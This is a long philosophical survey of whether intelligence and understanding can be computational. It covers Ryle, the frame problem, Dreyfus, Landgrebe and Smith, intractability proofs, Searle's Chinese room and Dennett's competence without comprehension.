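Choosing what to investigate and judging the answer may be harder for machines than proving a given statement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and companies have released stronger models since. Still, the difference from mathematics is plausible, because a program searching for a proof can check each attempt against exact rules, while a researcher with an open question also has to decide what would count as a good answer.

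## Whether skill in an open world can be computed

A nurse calming a confused patient has no standard of success as clear as a mathematician's standard for a proof, and no complete list of what might matter. Several philosophers have argued that this kind of skill can't be computation, because nobody could write down the rules for it. Many of their arguments develop an objection by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle to the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting rules in their heads.

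### Ryle's regress

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that to act intelligently is to act in a certain manner. A clown who trips on purpose makes much the same movements as a clumsy man who trips by accident. The clown is being clever, but Ryle held that he does one thing skilfully rather than first planning the fall and then falling.

Ryle also thought that asking how much intelligence someone has is like asking how much efficiency there is in British Railways. We can compare punctuality or accident rates with last year's, but these figures don't add up to an amount of efficiency. According to course notes from the University of the West Indies, the adverb "intelligently" may be more basic than the noun, but this probably doesn't rule out a general account. A quick marathon takes far longer than even a slow 1,000 metres, yet "quick" has the same meaning when applied to either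 race, roughly "in less time than is normal for this activity". "Intelligently" might likewise have the same meaning when applied to cooks and clowns.

Ryle's main argument is a regress. Suppose a cook salts a soup intelligently only because she first consulted a rule, such as "add salt late, because soup gets saltier as it boils down". She could consult rules stupidly, by picking the rule for bread or overlooking the ham that has already made the soup salty. So her consulting must be intelligent too, and on this theory she must first consult a rule about consulting rules, then another about that one, without end, and would never salt the soup. Since cooks do salt soup intelligently, some intelligent acts can't depend on an earlier act of consulting.

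The usual reply is that a machine can follow a rule without consulting it. The wooden rocker that distinguishes odd from even has no copy of its rule to look up; it just tips when a marble lands. A computer does fetch its instructions from memory, but its circuits need no instructions about how to fetch. In 1968 the philosopher Jerry Fodor imagined a little man in the head who reads out the steps for tying a shoe. He argued that the regress stops if we can break each step into operations so simple that the nervous system just performs them. The whole act may then be intelligent even though none of its smallest steps is.

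This seems a good answer. Ryle refuted the theory that every intelligent act has another intelligent act behind it, and a computational account doesn't have to include that theory. He could still object that a rule nobody consults only describes behaviour, as the laws of motion describe how planets move. But a programmer can change a computer's behaviour by changing only its stored instructions, and planets have no stored laws to change. It is harder to explain how the cook knows what matters about this particular soup.

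### The frame problem

McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, when they were working out how a program could use logic to reason about its own actions. For example, a household robot might have to carry a tray from the kitchen to the dining table. Its designers give it a list of facts and the rule that if it carries the tray somewhere, the tray is then in that place. The robot can deduce that the tray will be on the table. It can't deduce that the oven will still be off, because the rule implies nothing about things it doesn't mention. The designers could add a rule that carrying trays doesn't affect ovens. But with 100 changeable facts and 20 possible actions, they might need nearly 2,000 such rules, one for each action and each fact it leaves unchanged.

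Logicians have largely solved this version of the problem. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write one rule for each changeable fact, listing everything that can change it. The robot then needs 100 rules, and it treats a fact as unchanged if nothing on that fact's list has happened.

Philosophers use the same name for the broader problem of deciding which facts to think about. When a robot carries a tray, it matters that the teapot will move with the tray and that its lid may slide off. The oven doesn't matter unless somebody has left its door open across the robot's path. A guest's milk allergy doesn't affect how to carry the tray, but it does affect which jug should go on it.

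The robot could check everything it knows. If it knows 10,000 facts and takes a thousandth of a second to check each one, it needs ten seconds. But facts often matter only in combination, such as a wet floor and a child who is about to run in, and checking all of the roughly 50 million pairs would take nearly 14 hours. The designers could instead store a short list of what is relevant to carrying trays. The robot would then have to recognise when the circumstances called for a different list, and it would need to know which facts were relevant to that decision, which looks like Ryle's regress again.

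### Dreyfus and the sense of what matters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought no improvement in the lists would help. In *Intelligence*, John Haugeland describes the original edition of Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) as three roughly equal parts: a harsh survey of AI up to about 1970, an attack on four hidden assumptions, and a more tentative attempt to think about intelligence without them. The survey got the most attention and went out of date first. The four assumptions were that the brain works in discrete steps like a digital computer, that the mind applies rules to pieces of information, that all knowledge can be put into formal rules, and that the world consists of facts that make sense on their own.

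Dreyfus argued that which facts matter depends on the situation and on what the person in it cares about. In his view, a program that has only a list of facts needs more facts to work out which ones apply, and it has to interpret those as well. People avoid this problem because their bodies, habits and needs already involve them in the situation. Someone in a kitchen notices the smoking pan without first ruling out the colour of the walls. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also described how people acquire skills. A learner changes gear at a speed she reads off the dial, while an experienced driver responds to the feel of the car without thinking of a rule. The brothers concluded that the experienced driver had stopped using rules.

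That conclusion doesn't follow, because she may be following rules that she can't report, as people do when they speak their native language. But Dreyfus was right about the programs he attacked. Starting in 1984, the Cyc project had people type in millions of everyday facts and rules, and the resulting system never came close to ordinary common sense.

Much of this argument doesn't apply to learned networks. A network has no list of facts to search, so the 14-hour search never arises. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, and the network uses them to process a description of the kitchen with a fixed amount of calculation, however many facts it picked up in training. Most language models also have a learned mechanism called attention, which weights each earlier piece of the text by its relevance to the current one. The network can still be wrong about what matters. In 2023 Freda Shi and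 colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the scores of the language models they tested fell sharply. Those models are several generations old, though, and irrelevant details mislead people too.

Dreyfus accepted that neural networks do without explicit rules. He now argued that because any two things are alike in some respect, a network can generalise as people do only if it shares their sense of which similarities matter. He retold a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks had been taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, and the network had only learned to distinguish woods with shadows from woods without them. Dreyfus suspected that to generalise properly, a network would require something like a human body and human needs.

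This objection applies to learned networks, but it is a prediction about how they will behave, not a proof that a sense of what matters can't be computed. Training on human writing may also give a network some of that sense without a body, since people show what matters to them by what they choose to mention.

### The coping argument

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more mathematical argument in a 2021 article and a 2022 book. Jonathan Simon's *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024) reconstructs it as follows.

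1. Some complex systems can't be adequately modelled by computation.
2. We cope.
3. If our brains are computers, we cope only if we adequately model some of these complex systems around us.
4. So our brains are not computers.

A model is adequate, roughly, if its predictions are accurate enough for their purpose. These complex systems combine seven features. Their parts and boundaries change, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Energy from outside keeps them from settling down, and their surroundings alter what they can do. They are also non-ergodic, so averages over everything such a system might do don't show what it will do. Finally, they are chaotic, so small differences at the start become large ones later. If the error in a weather forecast doubled every two days, for example, forecasting 20 days further ahead would require measurements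 about 1,000 times as exact.

Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument, but he rejects one of the reasons for it. Landgrebe and Smith say that a computer is itself a simple, predictable "logic system", so it can only run models of logic systems. Simon replies that they confuse a mock-up with a description. A paper map can describe a river accurately even though it contains no water. He also mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. The patterns can become so complex that the only way to find out what they will do is to run the program.

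An approximate solution is sometimes enough. No general formula gives the paths of three bodies that attract one another, but NASA can approximate such paths well enough to hit an asteroid 160 metres across from 7 million miles away. Simon accepts that nobody can do the same for the stock market or next month's weather.

His main objection is that "cope" changes its meaning between the second premise and the third. If it means doing as well as we would with accurate models of the weather, the markets and one another, we don't cope. People pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella for a holiday, most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. If "cope" only means getting by, we do cope, but we don't need adequate models to do it. Simple rules of thumb are enough, and computers can follow those.

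The thermostat is an even simpler counterexample to the third premise. It keeps a house warm through weather nobody could have forecast a month earlier, because it only has to measure the current temperature and switch the furnace on or off. Simon makes a similar point about the Watt governor, a spinning device that regulates the speed of a steam engine. The governor is a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's own standard, although opponents of computationalism like to use it as a model of the mind.

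Simon limits his reply to intellectual coping, which leaves a gap, since Dreyfus's best examples were bodily skills. But some bodily skills seem to work like the thermostat. A fielder can run to catch a high ball in a gusty wind without predicting its path. Once the ball is on its way down, he can watch it and adjust his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant, and he will arrive where it lands. This rule turns what he sees into how fast he runs, so it is a computation, and by following it he can cope with the wind without modelling it. This doesn't show that every bodily skill follows such a rule.

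### The emulation argument

Landgrebe and Smith's other argument is about copying the brain. In Simon's version, it starts from the same first premise and continues:

- Our brains are complex systems of the kind that can't be adequately modelled.
- If they can't be adequately modelled, no computer can emulate them faithfully enough for whole brain emulation.
- If no computer can emulate them that faithfully, they are not computers.
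- So our brains are not computers.

Simon has some doubts about whether brains have all seven features but grants that they do. He then asks what "faithfully enough" means. If it means that the copy makes every choice a particular person would make, no model could guarantee this when the person faces a close decision, just as no forecast can tell days ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit. But that wouldn't show that the person's brain isn't a computer. Artificial neural networks compute, yet nobody can predict everything one will do without knowing the exact strengths of its connections.

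Alternatively, "faithfully enough" could mean that the copy is a good example of human-level intelligence. In that case, the difficulty of predicting a particular person is no obstacle. Meteorologists, similarly, can simulate a realistic hurricane without reproducing an actual one. Simon makes a comparison with the SP-1200, a sampling drum machine from the 1980s. People made music with it even though it could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing. A sceptic would have to show that what the machine lacked was essential to music, not just to sounding like a human drummer.

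This defeats the emulation argument as Simon states it, but it doesn't show that brains are computers. He says himself that if explaining how people deal with the world required something non-computational, a program would fail even as an example of human-level intelligence.

### Landgrebe and Smith on learned networks

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to compute a complex system's behaviour. They don't think the behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had both. Simulating a brain from physics would require the initial quantum state of about 10^26 particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain keeps exchanging energy and information. Their claim is weaker than "our brains are not computers". A program that reproduced human intelligence could exist even if nobody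 could ever find it, so the simulation claim would not be refuted.

We might find such a program by training a network, without knowing the equations. Optimists sometimes cite the universal approximation theorem, according to which a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, that it covers a fixed range of inputs whereas the world keeps producing new ones, and that it applies only if there is a stable function to approximate. All three objections are fair, and the theorem is weak evidence that a machine could learn to be intelligent.

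Landgrebe and Smith go further and argue that training can't succeed. A network learns by reducing its average error on a set of examples. Good results on those examples are evidence of good results later only if the later cases come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so the later cases will always come from a different distribution.

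Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average over many players grows by 5 percent a round. But a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, so a player who relied on the average and kept betting everything would typically lose about 5 percent a round and end up with almost nothing. A short program can do better by staking only a quarter of its money each round. Its money is then multiplied by 1.125 or 0.9, and grows by about 0.6 percent a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this example is regular and say that real complex systems are not, so their argument depends on irregularity and not on non-ergodicity.

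A process can be non-ergodic even if its distribution never changes. Suppose a bag contains coins with different biases, and each player draws one and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because a player's long-run share of heads need not match the average for the whole bag. Yet a program with data from many players can usually estimate the bias of a new player's coin roughly from her first few dozen tosses.

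The world also changes in ways that no training data covers, so a trained program has no guarantee of handling new cases. But it may still handle them, and people have no guarantee either. A doctor who trained before a new disease appeared also has to generalise from cases unlike the ones she now sees. If she succeeds, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that she uses something a program couldn't have, which the mathematics of training doesn't establish.

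Landgrebe and Smith also deny that test results prove that skill in an open world can be computed. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, presumably because these had been in their training data. Leading models scored about 23 percent on SWE-bench Pro, a later test designed to limit this, when it was released, compared with over 70 percent on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems were also longer and harder.

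These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which would have made the models' scores too low. A score of 23 percent on problems chosen to be unfamiliar is still evidence of some ability to deal with new cases. Memorised answers also couldn't explain the new mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026, if any of them hold up.

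### Relevance and living things

In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues argue that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. Their argument resembles Dreyfus's, but they apply it to all organisms, from bacteria to humans. Rules of inference work only on a well-defined problem. Before an organism can use any, they argue, it has to turn an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one by settling what is relevant. They trace this ability to the way living things produce and maintain themselves. In the abstract of a talk, Jaeger calls the process "beyond formalization" and concludes that cognition is not computational.

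Bacteria are an awkward example for Jaeger and colleagues. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims in a straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. If the concentration of food has been rising, it waits longer before tumbling, so it drifts towards the food. Biologists describe this with a simple rule that compares the present concentration with the one a few seconds earlier, and a small program can follow the same rule. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that biologists who use this rule take for granted that food matters to the bacterium, and that it matters only because the bacterium has to keep itself alive. That seems true, and it explains where the goal came from, but it doesn't show that anything non-computational happens when the bacterium pursues it.

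The Brain Inspired interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* argues that organisms make up their rules as they go along, so any formal model of one will turn out to be incomplete, and scientists will have to extend it. This may well be right, but we should expect models of any sufficiently complicated system to be incomplete, whether or not it computes. Our models of the Earth's climate are incomplete too, and that isn't evidence that the climate has a mind. A program that learns can also go beyond what its designers put in, as AlphaGo did.

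A blogger reviewing *Naturalizing relevance realization* objects that the paper relies on classical notions of computation and leaves out unconventional ways of processing information. The reviewer suggests that one of these might solve the problem of relevance within a computational account. If computation is any rule-governed transformation that we can state apart from its material, Jaeger and colleagues would have to show that no rule describes how an organism picks out what is relevant, not just that organisms don't work like digital computers.

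### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that cognition is computation. They claim to prove that nobody can build a human-like system by machine learning in any realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many error-free examples as she likes of what people do in given situations, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour is slightly more human-like than chance. If 2 of the 8 possible behaviours in a situation are ones people might choose, a random choice is human-like 25 percent of the time. The program has to beat this by a small margin, which may shrink as the situations get more complex, but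 not too fast. She needs only a non-negligible probability of finding such a program.

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none.

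1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her task.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and give her method the examples.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible if the usual belief about NP-hard problems is right. So she has no such method.

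van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that differs from people in an enormous number of situations, however impressive it looks. They add that building human cognition piece by piece wouldn't help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable too. They still think that computational ideas are useful for explaining the mind.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the second step. Dr. Ingenia needed a method that learns from examples of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to work on examples from any source, as long as a fast program could generate them. Human behaviour is far more structured than such examples need to be. People playing chess, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A proof that no method can learn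 from all such examples therefore doesn't show that no method can learn from examples of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. It would even apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no fast method can learn every pattern that looks learnable, and computer scientists have known something like this since the 1980s.

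One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes patterns as hard to learn as any cipher. Guerzhoy replies that the training data could include the intermediate steps as well as the answers, which may make learning much easier. If the data leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, learning is impossible but the task is no longer interesting. He thinks a successful proof would need a precise definition of "human-like". It would also have to deal with inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others, since a method biased towards the patterns in human behaviour might succeed where a blind search fails.

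Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is feasible. Children offer some evidence that it is, because they learn to behave as their families do within a few years. But they start with whatever evolution has built in, and nobody knows how much of that an engineer would have to reproduce.

### Bodies, soft fingers and digital agents

Dreyfus's appeal to the body is an objection to computation only if the body's contribution isn't computation. Brock (2024), a roboticist, thinks in *Intelligence as Computation* that the body does compute. He sees the contrast between a brain that computes and a body that does something else as a remnant of mind-body dualism, since the brain is part of the body and computer chips are physical too. He proposes that we distinguish ways of computing, such as digital, analogue and mechanical, and ask what each is good at. He says they can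 all compute the same things in principle, but a problem that is hard for one may be easy for another.

Suppose a robot has to pick up mugs of different shapes. If its fingers are rigid, a program has to work out where each finger should go. If they are made of soft rubber, the robot can close its hand and the fingers will bend to fit the mug. Brock would say the fingers do some of the computing. He thinks intelligence combines several kinds of computation and extends to interactions between the agent and its environment. He also thinks only computations that follow certain special principles are intelligent. He suggests some of these principles but regards them as still to be determined.

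Treating the bending of soft fingers as computation solves the problem about the body by defining computation very broadly. This invites the triviality objection, because a cushion also bends to fit a mug. Piccinini's account would exclude both the cushion and the fingers, because the fingers' job depends on the softness of their material, and a pattern of voltages couldn't hold a mug. On his account, soft fingers reduce the amount of computation a robot needs. McCarthy's "computational part" fits this account better than the broad definition, since he wanted to separate thought from other causes of success. On either view, a designer who ignores the body will misjudge how much the brain has to do.

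In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue that an intelligent agent doesn't need a body. They use "embodiment" to mean presence in physical space and "grounding" to mean tying symbols consistently to things outside the symbols. For example, a share-trading program's symbol for a price is grounded if the symbol follows the actual price and the program loses money when it gets the price wrong. They define intelligence by four properties and consider what each requires.

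- *Prediction* needs neither grounding nor a body. Language models predict text very well from its statistical patterns.
- *Motivation* requires ranking some states as better than others, and symbols alone provide no ranking, so this needs grounding.
- *Understanding causes* requires acting and seeing what changes, but the changes could be in files or on websites.
- *Learning from experience* requires feedback about which states are better, which again needs grounding but not a body.

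One example is a program that has to earn a set amount of money on the internet. It looks for work it can sell, such as correcting code, compares what each kind of job earns and does more of what pays best. A human helper transfers the money and completes the checks that keep out bots, but all the ideas must come from the program.

The program deserves credit for what it does through the helper's body if it chooses every step, just as a paralysed chess player gets credit for her moves when somebody else moves the pieces. The definition of intelligence is the weaker part of the argument. None of its four properties mentions handling objects, the sort of ability that, as Mitchell noted, common definitions of AGI have dropped. Ma and Narayanan say that an agent without a body may lack physical intuition but doesn't need it to be intelligent. Someone who thinks a good carpenter's feel for wood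 is part of her intelligence will disagree, and Ma and Narayanan admit that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because it is hard to build a digital world as rich and consistent as the physical one.

Ma and Narayanan disagree most directly with Jaeger and colleagues about survival. Some biologists and neuroscientists think intelligence grows out of an organism's efforts to keep itself alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just a long and difficult goal in a changing environment, and that a sufficiently difficult digital goal could take its place. They are right by McCarthy's definition, which requires the ability to achieve goals but doesn't specify where the goals come from.

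## Whether intelligence requires understanding and judgement about ends

Ma and Narayanan's program earns money by correcting strangers' code. One critic might object that it doesn't understand the code, because it only turns strings of symbols into other strings. Another might object that a really intelligent agent would ask whether the money was worth earning. These objections are separate, because an engineer can understand her work fully without ever asking whether it is worth doing.

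### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this say he didn't eat the hamburger, although nobody told them so. A program with stored information about restaurants could give the same answer, and some researchers said it literally understood the story.

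Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, replied by imagining himself in the computer's place. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, and the rules identify each symbol only by its shape. When people outside pass in Chinese questions, he uses the rules to choose which symbols to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. But he doesn't understand a word of them. He argues that if following the program doesn't make him understand Chinese, it can't make a computer understand it either, because the computer has nothing he lacks.

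The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the general argument as Searle stated it in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal. They work on symbols according to their shape, not their meaning.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is *about* a hamburger. (Philosophers call this aboutness intentionality.)
3. Form by itself neither constitutes content nor is enough to produce it.
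4. So programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor are enough to produce them.

The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines, but he denies that running the right program is enough to make anything think. He thinks brains produce understanding through their chemistry, much as plants produce sugar, and that whether other materials can do it too is an empirical question.

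### The systems, robot and brain-simulator replies

The systems reply holds that the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the man, the rulebook and the scratch paper together understand Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the whole system, Searle argues, but still wouldn't know which symbol meant "hamburger".

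This answer assumes that Searle must understand whatever a system inside him understands. The philosopher David Cole gave a reason to doubt this assumption. If people ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies won't give Searle's height or his breakfast, because they come from the program and its stored information. If anyone understands these questions, it is the person the replies describe, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence about whether that person understands them.

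Many wholes can do something that none of their parts can. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium passing binary numbers to one another, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. But translating a sentence may not require understanding it, and Mickevich's hero concludes that the students have proved it doesn't. Searle complains that the systems reply is just an assertion that the system understands. He adds that if inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too. Piccinini's account would exclude the stomach, which doesn't compute, but not a pocket calculator. The systems reply therefore shows a gap in Searle's reasoning without showing that the room understands Chinese.

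The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbol for hamburgers has some connection with hamburgers. Searle says this concedes his point, because it adds something to manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Jerry Fodor objected that a man in the robot's head may be the wrong sort of connection between symbols and the world, so the man's failure to understand doesn't show that every connection would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right sort was.

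Someone who holds the identity claim can make the concession without giving up the claim, because she already holds that a program is not enough without success in an environment.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies the firing of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain as she understands a story. Searle replaces the computer with a man who operates valves in a network of water pipes, with a connection for each one in her brain. He finds it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. He says the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

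The pipes are less persuasive than the original room. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* points out that Searle's innovation was to put the reader inside the system, carrying out the procedure, where earlier thought experiments had described a system from outside. In the room, Searle can report that he doesn't understand Chinese. With the pipes he has to rely on a feeling that plumbing can't understand anything, and such feelings can be wrong. Paul and Patricia Churchland illustrated this with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second, and he can wave the magnet only a few times. (The Churchlands agreed that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but they blamed its kind of program.)

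Another difficulty for Searle is an imagined patient whose surgeons replace his nerve cells one at a time with devices that respond to signals in exactly the same way. He goes on talking as before. If the devices lack the brain's special power, he must at some stage stop meaning what he says, though neither he nor his friends could say when. This makes Searle's view harder to believe but doesn't refute it, because a heap of sand also disappears if we take away one grain at a time, even though no single grain makes the difference.

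Chalmers used a parody to attack Searle's step from what a program's form lacks to what a running program lacks. Recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to treat the written recipe and the baking as the same thing. Running a program, like baking, is a physical process with physical effects. Searle could reply that a recipe names its ingredients, whereas a program can run on silicon, water pipes or people. Anything the program produces on all of them must depend on the pattern they share. So the parody refutes the short argument, but it leaves open whether understanding depends on the material, as crumbliness does, or on the pattern, as adding does.

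### Choi's answer and its limits

Choi, whose density measure separates a stored list from a method, thinks both sides neglected the rulebook. People can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book can list infinitely many products, so the book must contain a method. Choi says the intelligence is in the book. Searle can accept that the book contains a method. He allowed the designers any program they liked, and a man could use a general method to turn the symbols for 34 × 27 into the symbols for 918 without knowing that they were numbers.

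Choi's more important claim is that Searle's third premise is false wherever someone can specify which outputs are correct. He takes syntax to be the selection of components and their order. "The cat sat on the coffee" contains a wrong word, and "The mat sat on the cat" has its words in the wrong order. Long multiplication also gives wrong answers if we change which operations we use or their order. Within such a domain, Choi identifies meaning with the arrangement that gives correct outputs for all inputs, so he thinks a system with that arrangement does not lack meaning there.

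One difficulty is that the same arrangement can have different meanings. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, and its output is at high voltage only when both inputs are. If high stands for "true" and low for "false", the circuit computes "and". If high stands for "false" and low for "true", the output is false only when both inputs are false, so the circuit computes "or". Choi accepts that an arrangement has meaning only together with a specified domain. Searle would ask who specifies it. If the users do, the meaning comes from them, as he always said. Choi could answer that the circuit's job determines the meaning, for instance if a high output opens a safe and each input comes from a key. But this appeals to the circuit's connections with the world, as the robot reply does.

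Choi recognises that in some domains, such as style and creative work, correctness depends on who is judging, and suggests that data about people's preferences could supply the standard. Suppose a man wants help with a letter to his sister, to whom he hasn't spoken for ten years. Seven readers out of ten prefer a warm draft to a brief one, so a program trained on their ratings recommends the warm one. But his sister may distrust warmth from him. Even if the designers used her reactions instead, he might owe her an apology that she wouldn't enjoy reading. He wants to know what he ought to write, and the ratings only record what people like. Until somebody decides what would make a letter correct, Choi's argument doesn't apply to it.

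Choi also excludes any domain in which a correct answer requires experience, and he fairly describes his account as "a competing frame rather than a refutation" of Searle. For multiplication, his account of knowing how to do something is attractive. Searle's objection concerned what the symbols are about, and Choi answers it by proposing that aboutness is nothing more than a finite mechanism that generalises.

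### Whether the argument concerns intelligence

Searle's thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so whatever produces them can achieve the goals of a conversation. Searle says that his adding machine has "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", and he could say much the same about the room. He therefore does not dispute the simulation claim as far as behaviour is concerned. He contradicts the identity claim only if intelligence includes understanding in his sense.

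His argument bears more directly on the explanatory claim, because he also denies that the program explains how people understand stories. But his case is weaker there. He admits he hasn't ruled out that his understanding of English is just more symbol manipulation. He says only that the idea seems incredible and that nobody has given him a reason to believe it. Whether there is such a reason depends on how well computational theories explain how people read and reason, which a thought experiment can't establish.

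Speed may matter to intelligence without mattering to understanding. If a program takes a trillion steps to choose each word and the man in Searle's Chinese room does one step a second, each word takes him about 32,000 years. Daniel Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with changes around it can't look after itself. Tim Maudlin replied that extreme slowness doesn't rule out thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Searle's main claim is about understanding rather than intelligence, and that the existence of aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do wouldn't show that we don't understand our own languages.

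Dennett seems right about intelligence and Maudlin about understanding. By McCarthy's definition, the man with the rulebook is hopeless at conversation, while a fast computer running the same program is good at it. Searle holds that neither understands anything, so he and McCarthy are describing different things.

### Competence without comprehension

Dennett's *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”* (2009) credits Darwin and Turing with showing that success doesn't require prior understanding, contrary to what people usually assume. Darwin showed that natural selection can produce eyes and wings without any understanding, and Turing showed that a machine can calculate perfectly without understanding arithmetic. Dennett's *Atlantic* essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* calls this "competence without comprehension".

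Dennett exaggerates the contrast between human computers and machines when he writes that, before Turing, computers were people who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Most of Prony's workers knew only how to add and subtract, and during the Second World War Turing himself wrote instructions for human computers who didn't need to know what their calculations were for. These cases still support Dennett's broader argument, because they show that people too can be competent at a task they don't comprehend.

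Dennett thinks comprehension is real, but in a talk for Big Think he called it an effect of many competences and denied that it was an independent source of them. A girl learns to share out sweets equally, then to write the sum down, then to check it by multiplying, then to explain it to her brother. By the end she understands division, though there was no moment when understanding arrived as something extra. On this view, a room that could do everything a Chinese speaker does in conversation would have a great deal of comprehension, and Searle is wrong to say it would have none. In a passage quoted by the blog post *Competence without comprehension* (2012), Dennett allows that it is almost always right for human pupils to aim at comprehension first. He suspects that this principle of education is one reason people resist both evolution and artificial intelligence.

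Understanding often makes a practical difference. Two pupils can both solve equations such as 3x + 5 = 11, one by a memorised routine and the other because she sees why the routine works. Their teacher then sets 3x + 5 = 3x + 7. The first pupil gets 5 = 7 and thinks he has made a mistake, while the second sees that no number can satisfy the equation. Her understanding is a further ability that the teacher can test. If intelligence is defined by success, this ability already counts towards it, and whether machines have such understanding is a question about what they can do.

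Searle has a different kind of understanding in mind, because the room would handle the teacher's trick question as well as any Chinese speaker, and no conversation could reveal what it lacked. When asked in 2024 whether it understood English words, ChatGPT said yes, but when asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it agreed that it lacked genuine comprehension. Its training text contains both opinions, so neither answer is good evidence of whether it understands. There may still be a fact about whether the room's symbols mean anything to it, but whether a system must have such understanding before we call it intelligent is largely a decision about how to use the word.

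### Weizenbaum and Cantwell Smith on judgement

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1887 that a reasoning machine "cannot find its own problems" (cited in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*). Many later critics have granted that machines can calculate how to reach a goal, but objected that they can't judge which goals are worth reaching.

Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written a program that imitated a psychiatrist, made this objection in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He distinguished deciding, which a program can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement. He reported that McCarthy had asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer, and that McCarthy's own answer was "Nothing". Weizenbaum thought that even asking the question was obscene.

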